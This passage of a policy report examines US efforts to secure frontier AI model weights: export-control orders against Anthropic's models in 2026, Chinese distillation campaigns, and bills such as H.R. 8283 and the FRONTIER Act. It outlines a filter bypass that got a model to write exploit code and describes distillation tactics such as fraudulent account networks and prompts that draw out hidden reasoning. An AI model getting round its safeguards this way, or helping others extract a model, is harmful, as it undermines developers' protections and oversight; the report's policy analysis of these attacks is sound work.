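- run an insider-threat programme, and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

Any route fast enough to carry the weights out within six months could offer only a narrow, well-defined interface. For a one-terabyte model, that means any route faster than about half a megabit per second, a speed that could still carry around 10,000 words a second.

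BIS based the staff checks on employment history rather than nationality. Someone who had worked for a private company in China needed extra vetting but could still get access. Operators also had to treat proprietary training techniques as highly confidential, which gave algorithmic insights some protection.

These duties were far more specific than anything in S. 5616 or the state laws, but they applied only to exports, so a company that kept its weights in California did not have to meet them.

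No company had to follow the conditions. The main security requirements were due to apply from January 2026 and the rest of the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". The text may still be in the regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, refers to a policy of not enforcing the rule, and a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still contained the conditions for storing weights. If BIS never formally deleted them, a later administration might be able to revive them faster than it could write new ones.

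### From the letter of 12 June to the withdrawal of 30 June

Thirteen months after dropping the rule, the Commerce Department imposed a much broader control on a single company, Anthropic. The company had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters to stop people using it for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

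Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their findings reached the administration. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

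On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Until further notice, the company needed a licence before giving either model to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

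Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users, including Americans. On Monday 15 June, its technical staff met Commerce officials. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from the people who fix software flaws.

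On 18 June four members of the House sent Lutnick a list of questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington.

Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

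On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to several commitments, including one to detect and address security problems proactively. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

### What an "is informed" letter is

BIS normally controls a product by publishing a rule that companies can comment on. It can instead send one company a confidential "is informed" letter that requires a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

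Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military's intelligence services will get them.

The second power is a poor match for the order, because the regulation covers intelligence services from listed countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered even a Canadian using Fable 5 to summarise a contract. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but that there was no precedent for using this worry to justify a worldwide requirement.

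### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. Whether the order is legal depends largely on what, if anything, Anthropic exports in that exchange. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possible exports: the weights, the content of the model's replies, or access to the running model.

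Model weights are the easiest case for export controls because they are the technology itself. Controlling them would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, but it would affect employees through the deemed export rule. That rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in San Francisco as an export to that person's home country, so a company would probably need a licence before letting an engineer on a temporary visa work directly with the weights.

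Some of a model's replies might also count as exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable 5 wrote a crucial part of such a tool for a foreign customer, Anthropic might have exported technology. But this argument could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous replies, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's order also named the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of output.

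The order seems to depend on the weakest basis, access to the running model. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies still rely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS did not already have it. A vote in one chamber is only weak evidence of what existing law means, but BIS will find it harder to dismiss its own opinions.

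Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipated that the government might cite distillation to argue that access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay responded by comparing access to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

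The comparison works well for someone who asks a few questions a day. It is less convincing for a rival that sends millions of queries through fake accounts, but such abuse would justify acting against those accounts rather than against every foreigner. Members of Congress have proposed sanctions on companies that copy models this way.

The essay also suggested that Anthropic could use an exemption for widely distributed software. This defence seems weaker, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that using a model is different from receiving it.

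Legion LegalTech sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials were worried about misuse by people with ordinary access, and nobody in the government publicly alleged that anyone had stolen weights. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

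Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed how serious the bypass was. The company said the bypass exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, and that no developer can currently make a model impossible to trick. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, no frontier developer could release anything.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, and all of them could write the same exploit code. If a Chinese model could already do this, the ban did not keep the ability from China.

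Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it tested, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison. The government has not published its own evidence. Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the filters from before and after the dispute and found both extraordinarily strong.

These tests show that this bypass gave an attacker little help, but a better one could still be dangerous. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. Officials could reasonably have wanted stronger filters before someone found a broader bypass. Their reason for restricting only foreigners is less clear, since an American criminal could have used the same method.

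### The charge of political motive

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the two were still in court over it. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the June order, writing that each day proved he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

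There is also evidence against this explanation. The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem. In late June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to a small group of partners, although OpenAI agreed and received no export control order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, even though a longer ban would have hurt the company more.

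A likely explanation is that officials had a real concern and bad relations made them quicker to use force when Anthropic resisted. The evidence doesn't show how much the bad relations mattered. Because the process is secret, outsiders can't compare how BIS treated Anthropic with how it would treat a company the administration liked, which makes suspicion hard to dispel.

### Questions from Congress

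Two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, asked Lutnick 12 questions in the letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence connected the models to foreign military intelligence, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the consultation process for controlling an emerging technology. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters.

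They asked for a reply by 26 June, the day of the partial release. It is unclear whether they got one, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some similar questions before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He denied that the order was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessing models was CAISI's job.

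Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler pointed to the president's executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to voluntarily share new models with the government before release. He added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not share them.

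That remark makes compliance with the voluntary system seem less optional. It may also make the system more effective, at least until a company successfully challenges one of these letters in court.

### What export controls can do about theft

The June order did not make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic could comply by cutting off customers, without changing who could copy the weights or how fast data could leave its servers. Anthropic then addressed the Amazon report by training a better filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but someone who had stolen the weights could run the model without the filter.

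An export control works mainly on companies and people who intend to obey it, so it would do little to stop a thief. It might still help prosecutors punish a theft after the model had gone. Linwei Ding's economic espionage convictions failed because the government could not prove that he had meant to benefit China when he copied Google's files. If weights were a controlled item, prosecutors could charge someone who knowingly sent them abroad without a licence, and would not have to prove that the person intended to help a foreign government.

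Export controls could do more to prevent theft if BIS attached security conditions to licences, as it planned to do in 2025. The rule on deemed exports could extend these conditions to buildings in the United States. Nearly every frontier developer employs foreign researchers, and if weights were subject to export controls, developers would need licences to let those researchers work with the weights directly. BIS could then grant the licences only to companies that capped outgoing data, monitored access and vetted staff of every nationality.

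This would be an indirect way to impose a security standard, and companies might respond by keeping foreign researchers away from the weights instead of improving security. Rozenshtein warned that even a short-term control could exclude some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model, and that a lasting one would make it very hard to recruit foreign talent. Lutnick's first letter shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, and his second restored their access only to Mythos 5. A law that directly required good security would avoid this problem because it would not depend on anyone's nationality.

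Doubts about whether answering a prompt is an export do not weaken the case for controlling weights, because sending a copy of the weights abroad is much closer to what export law has always covered. BIS made this distinction in 2025, when it controlled weights but let foreign customers use the models remotely. A narrower "is informed" letter could, for example, stop a company from moving its best model to a poorly guarded foreign data centre while BIS wrote a general rule.

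## Bills against copying models through their outputs

Distillation, or training a rival model on another model's answers, requires only a customer's login. A developer can therefore lose some of its model's value even if the weights are perfectly secure.

Congress took up the problem after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI looked into whether DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. That April, the House Select Committee on China found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Mahmood (2026) quotes this finding in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* and adds that R1's base model often identified itself as ChatGPT. The misidentification is weak evidence of distillation, because any company that trains on web pages will collect some text written by ChatGPT.

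### The campaigns American companies reported

Much better evidence came in February 2026. OpenAI told lawmakers that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models.

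| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of tools |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces worked examples for another model to learn from. It also had Claude score answers, and a developer can use such scores to train its own model by trial and error.

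The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

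Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying data, and it has a commercial interest because it loses customers to cheap Chinese models. But OpenAI and Google reported similar behaviour, and the US government later made the same accusation using its own information.

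On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. Trump was about to visit Beijing at the time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

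### China's replies and the case of Kimi K3

China's embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The day after the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry said the charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate but object to false accounts and efforts to get around blocks, which the ministry's defense of the technique does not address.

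One accusation seems less certain. On 22 July Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its new model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day. That day, Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some experts doubted Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities because the two models were released so close together.

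The dates support the doubters, because Moonshot had very little time to build most of a leading model's abilities from Fable 5. Under the Commerce Department's order, Fable 5 had been available for only about three days in June and two weeks in July when Moonshot unveiled K3. Moonshot could still have used Fable for late improvements, since a copying campaign can switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

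### The Select Committee's second report and the April hearings

In April 2026, the Select Committee released a report on how Chinese organisations get access to closed American models. According to *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Straits Times, the committee identified two public code tools and three intermediaries that provided this access to users including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, and Tsinghua and Peking universities. The committee wanted the Commerce Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage and to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. It also wanted cases referred to the Justice Department.

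Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, testified to the committee on 16 April that Chinese AI development is "largely founded" on distillation. He noted that the best Chinese models stay about seven months behind the best American ones, and said independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. This argument is weak, because Chinese companies would also trail at a steady distance if they learned from published papers, or if they had fewer chips but added to them at a similar rate to American companies. Mahmood himself said it was hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

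His proposals went beyond distillation. He suggested a task force under the NSA's AI Security Center to share intelligence and best practices, and exercises in which the NSA would attack companies' systems. He also suggested that Congress consider letting the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every large American developer, whereas Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act covers only the Pentagon's suppliers.

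Helen Toner, who had testified about AI secrets to a House committee in 2025, appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but thought this was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She wrote that Chinese researchers are innovative, and that hacking and insiders also threaten American secrets.

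Toner warned that policies aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good. They might restrict how American companies sell their products, or take staff away from detecting Chinese hackers who use the same models. She preferred measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence on misuse. She also wanted the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their campaigns and whether their government helps them.

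Five months later, the three agencies took a position much closer to Mahmood's. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies may have classified evidence for this. The public evidence shows that the companies tried hard and collected a lot, but not how much worse their models would be without distillation.

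### What a copier gets compared with the weights

Distillation provides only training data, not the complete model a thief would get by stealing the weights. Toner explained that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of development but cannot copy a whole model, so anyone using it still needs their own researchers, chips and partly trained model.

If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 1,000 words, the three companies together collected 16 billion words. Frontier developers train on several trillion words, and 16 billion would be around half of 1% of a three-trillion-word collection. That share understates the value of the exchanges, because carefully chosen examples late in training can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. According to Mahmood, DeepSeek probably needed only a few thousand samples in its original campaign. Still,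 a distilled model improves mainly at the tasks the exchanges cover, which is presumably why all three companies concentrated on a few valuable skills.

Distillation has one advantage over theft, because stolen weights become outdated while a distiller with working accounts can start learning from each new release on the day it appears. This also gives the developer repeated chances to catch the distiller. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced further defences in October 2026, including a restriction on editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning.

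Anthropic also argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. The worry is reasonable, particularly if the distiller publishes the model's weights. But a distiller can train its own safeguards into the model, and whether it does depends more on the company than on the technique.

### Whether it is theft

Distillation usually resembles fraud and breach of contract more than it resembles the theft of model weights, though American officials and companies regularly call it theft. The distiller is usually a customer who pays for a model's answers, lies about its identity and uses the answers for a purpose the provider forbids. Existing law seems to cover parts of this conduct.

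OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the campaigns to copy their models broke their terms of service. Breach of contract is the clearest violation, but a company would have to sue a defendant in China that hid its identity with resellers and false names, and then collect any damages.

**Copyright.** US copyright protects works by human authors, so copying an answer that a model wrote by itself may not be infringement. It is also awkward for American developers to complain about copying. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that media organisations and artists are suing them for training on their work without permission or payment.

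Toner thought that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Federal law lists misrepresentation among those means, which helps a company deceived by false accounts. But the law also permits reverse engineering, and an answer sold to millions of customers is hardly secret. A developer probably has the strongest claim over reasoning that it hides from users and that a distiller tricks the model into revealing.

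The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the act does not cover people who misuse information they were entitled to obtain, so a user who breaks an AI company's rules on how its model's answers may be used probably does not violate it. Prosecutors would have a better case against someone who used stolen credentials or kept opening accounts after a ban.

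The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concluded that computer-crime and trade secret laws are probably not enough to deal with coordinated campaigns linked to a foreign government. Part of the difficulty is practical, since an American court can't easily punish an engineer in Beijing, even if the engineer has broken US law.

Any new law also has to leave room for ordinary uses of distillation. Google researchers developed the best-known form of the technique in 2015 to make smaller models, cheaper to run, and Google still makes its Gemini Flash models this way. Academics often train on the outputs of commercial models too. Toner wrote that people in the field largely accept this as long as the researchers are not building a competing product.

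### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. It would punish foreign distillers and the resellers that supply them. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The extraction must also meet at least one of these conditions:

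- it gets around technical, contractual or geographic restrictions or identity checks
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the distiller's purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, coordination between accounts, or a match between the queries and another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same signs. They are sensible evidence, though eSecurity Planet noted that large business customers can produce some of them too.

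The definition of a model extraction attack is broad because breaking the terms of service is enough, even without deception. A student in Toronto who opened an account in their own name, collected 5,000 answers and trained a small medical model on them would be committing such an attack if the terms forbade it. The bill mainly targets China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack, even one from an allied country such as Canada. It does not include an American who does the same.

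Although officials would be very unlikely to sanction the student, the bill would let companies decide what counts as a threat to national security, because they write their own terms and can change them at any time. 何 (2026) reported in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics wanted the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That would exclude the student and still cover everything Anthropic described in February. The critics also wanted explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

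The secretary of state, working with other agencies, would have 180 days to determine who had carried out attacks or run fraudulent account networks. The State Department would publish the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Companies could report attacks confidentially, and the department could not publish their confidential information without permission.

The bill as introduced sets no standard of proof for listing a company and gives a listed company no procedure for challenging the finding. Much of the evidence would come from the company's American competitors, and the public might never see it. Critics therefore asked for a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation. The request seems modest, since Anthropic has already published a summary of its own.

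### The sanctions and the bill's progress

Under the bill, a committee of agencies would vote on adding offenders, and companies they own at least half of, to the Entity List. The president could also freeze offenders' property in the United States and ban Americans from dealing with them.

An Entity List designation would mostly restrict what American companies may send the offender. It might not stop the offender from querying a model, since BIS has said that remote use of software is not an export. China's AI companies already face limits on buying the best American chips, so the listing might hurt them less than it would hurt another business. Freezing property and banning transactions would go further, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* warned that such sanctions could disrupt payments and hosting, and raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on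 openly published Chinese models.

As introduced, the bill oddly requires an Entity List vote only on offenders identified after the initial assessment is complete, so the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not by themselves require a vote. If the agencies took the full 180 days for the assessment, they would have 30 days to detect a new attack before the vote was due on day 210. The sponsors may have wanted to give companies a chance to stop, or the timing may be a drafting mistake. The president could still impose the financial sanctions for the earlier campaigns.

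All the penalties are optional. Just Security defended this, arguing that the president can bargain with a threat only if he is free not to carry it out. That argument holds if the threat is credible, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the White House's similarly open-ended promise to "explore" ways of holding Chinese companies accountable would frighten them.

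The administration can act without the bill. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government could already sanction foreign companies for stealing from American ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Zhou found in mid-October that the administration had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation. The bill's main effect would therefore be to make officials investigate, name offenders and report to Congress, which would make inaction harder to explain.

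Supporters see legislation against distillation as a complement to chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argued that China gets around those controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. This overstates how far distillation can replace chips, since distilling a model still requires them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The amendments may have changed some of the details above. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Its best chance of passing this year was as part of the annual defence bill. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to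 attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill, but did not mention H.R. 8283. Like other unfinished bills, H.R. 8283 will expire when this Congress ends.

### The bill asking for guidance

On 22 October 2026, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct NIST to work with AI companies to define distillation attacks and then to develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The bill would impose no penalties. A separate roundtable would develop standards for using AI to defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services.

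Harrigan told Johnson that China might be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind while American companies spend heavily. He said China could copy their work for 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake them if the American market faltered. The strategy is plausible but risky, because a country that depends on copying may not have the researchers or chips it needs when it wants to lead.

MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reported that NIST would have to start talking to companies within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of establishing them. The bill sets no deadline for establishing them. Companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba could not take part.

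The definition may be the most useful result. NIST would have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing between open models that has helped the field advance, as Johnson noted. A careful technical definition could later replace H.R. 8283's reliance on terms of service. The defensive advice would add less, because the September advisory already recommends better detection, changing the model's responses when a company suspects distillation, and sharing intelligence.

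A distiller banned by Anthropic can move to OpenAI the same day, so the companies benefit from telling each other which accounts and networks to block. They already share some of this information, but Toner wrote that their lawyers advise them to limit it in case it breaks antitrust law. More guidance from NIST would not remove this legal obstacle. Toner wanted the Justice Department to confirm that cooperation on security is allowed. An article in Just Security proposed that Congress protect such cooperation by law and suggested adding the protection to H.R. 8283.

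## Federal oversight of frontier developers in 2026

While some members of Congress worked on distillation, the White House and other members proposed broader oversight of frontier developers. They were mainly worried that people might misuse powerful models or lose control of them. But their proposals also affect how companies guard model weights and who finds out when someone steals them.

### Executive Order 14409

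On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but no other provision requires AI companies to carry out that policy.

Its firmest instructions are to the government. For example, the Pentagon had 30 days to start prioritising the defence of its own networks. The attorney general must also prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That would include a hacker who used AI to get into an AI company, but not an employee like Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files with his ordinary login.

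The order creates a voluntary arrangement for developers. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model counts, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It can also work with officials to choose those partners.

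This access comes with "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, among other things. They seem to cover how the government handles a model, not how the developer stores it, so a company whose own security was only at SL2 could take part. The order does not specify whether agencies would receive a copy of the weights or only use the model on the developer's servers. The requirements would matter most if agencies received a copy, because spies would then have a second place to steal the weights from. Using the model on the developer's servers would not make the weights any easier to copy.

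The order's section on frontier models also explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This does not rule out other security rules, such as a law requiring all developers to cap their outgoing data, but the order gives no agency the power to impose them.

An early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, and a later one asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even the final version could let officials punish companies in conflict with the administration. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models under export law, not this order, which gives companies a reason to be careful about what they share.

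### The unpublished framework

Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what they had produced. The tests and thresholds are classified, and the administration had not published the framework itself, which is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

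An official told CBS News that the White House would talk to companies that week about its framework for testing AI models, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. Hiding the general terms on which agencies receive a model is harder to justify. Outsiders can't tell whether officials take copies of the weights, how many people can access them, or whether the government must tell a company about a leak. The framework might also ask developers to improve their own security, but they would be free to refuse.

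### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the same week as the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists several provisions that bear on theft:

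- Developers with revenue above $500 million would publish and follow a safety framework that covered the security of their weights.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days.
- The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report on how companies protect weights and whether that protection is sufficient.
- Congress would extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust concerns.
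- AI companies could not retaliate against employees or contractors who reported violations of federal AI law.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. They kept the framework and shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but left out the other three provisions.

Two of the omissions are unfortunate. An official study of weight security would have improved on the current rough public estimates. The information-sharing law might have eased the antitrust worries that Helen Toner described, at least for ordinary hacking. The sponsors may have left these parts out to make the bill shorter and easier to pass, and Congress could still enact them separately.

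### What developers would have to do about security

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three groups. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The spending test brings in well-funded companies that have few customers but may have models worth stealing.

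A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem as training gets more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, in two years a company could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing power. The bill would place no requirements on that company, although its model would be as useful to a thief as one covered today.

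The bill would require large developers to write, follow and publish a framework that includes "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The state laws have a very similar clause, but "nonpublic" is a better word than their "unreleased" because it clearly covers the weights of a commercial chatbot that anyone can use but nobody can download. Like the state laws, the bill does not protect algorithmic insights.

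The bill also goes beyond the state laws by giving the under secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, including their security sections. The under secretary could use this power to require something close to SL3, or could require only that companies describe certain subjects, such as access controls and staff vetting. The bill does not specify which, and a company could argue in court that a rule about frameworks cannot dictate how it builds its servers.

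Every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework, as Illinois will require from 2028. Very large developers, probably about five companies, would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough, which would make it harder for them to avoid trouble by promising very little. This organisation would report at least every six months and recommend corrections.

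But the verifiers would judge a framework by how well it limits catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes risks from storing a model, so it probably covers a failure to protect a model from terrorists. It fits economic espionage less well, because if China stole a model to speed up its own AI research, the US could lose a great deal without any such incident. A verifier could therefore approve defences that would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service.

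### The report within 72 hours

The FRONTIER Act treats unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident even if no one has been hurt. Any frontier developer, including one with no revenue, would have to notify the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe such an incident had happened. S. 5601 would set the same deadline for reporting acute risks at the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers, but the FRONTIER Act would apply to frontier developers regardless of who their customers are.

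If a foreign intelligence service bribed an administrator to copy a model, the state laws would not require the company to report it until someone was hurt, but the FRONTIER Act would give the company three days to report it. If managers had suspended a promised two-person rule for 90 days beforehand, the company could owe up to $90 million, because the maximum fine of $1 million applies separately to each day of a violation.

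Incidents that don't involve access to model weights would remain unreported. Examples include the 2023 breach at OpenAI, the recorder in its conference room, the contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models, and distillation.

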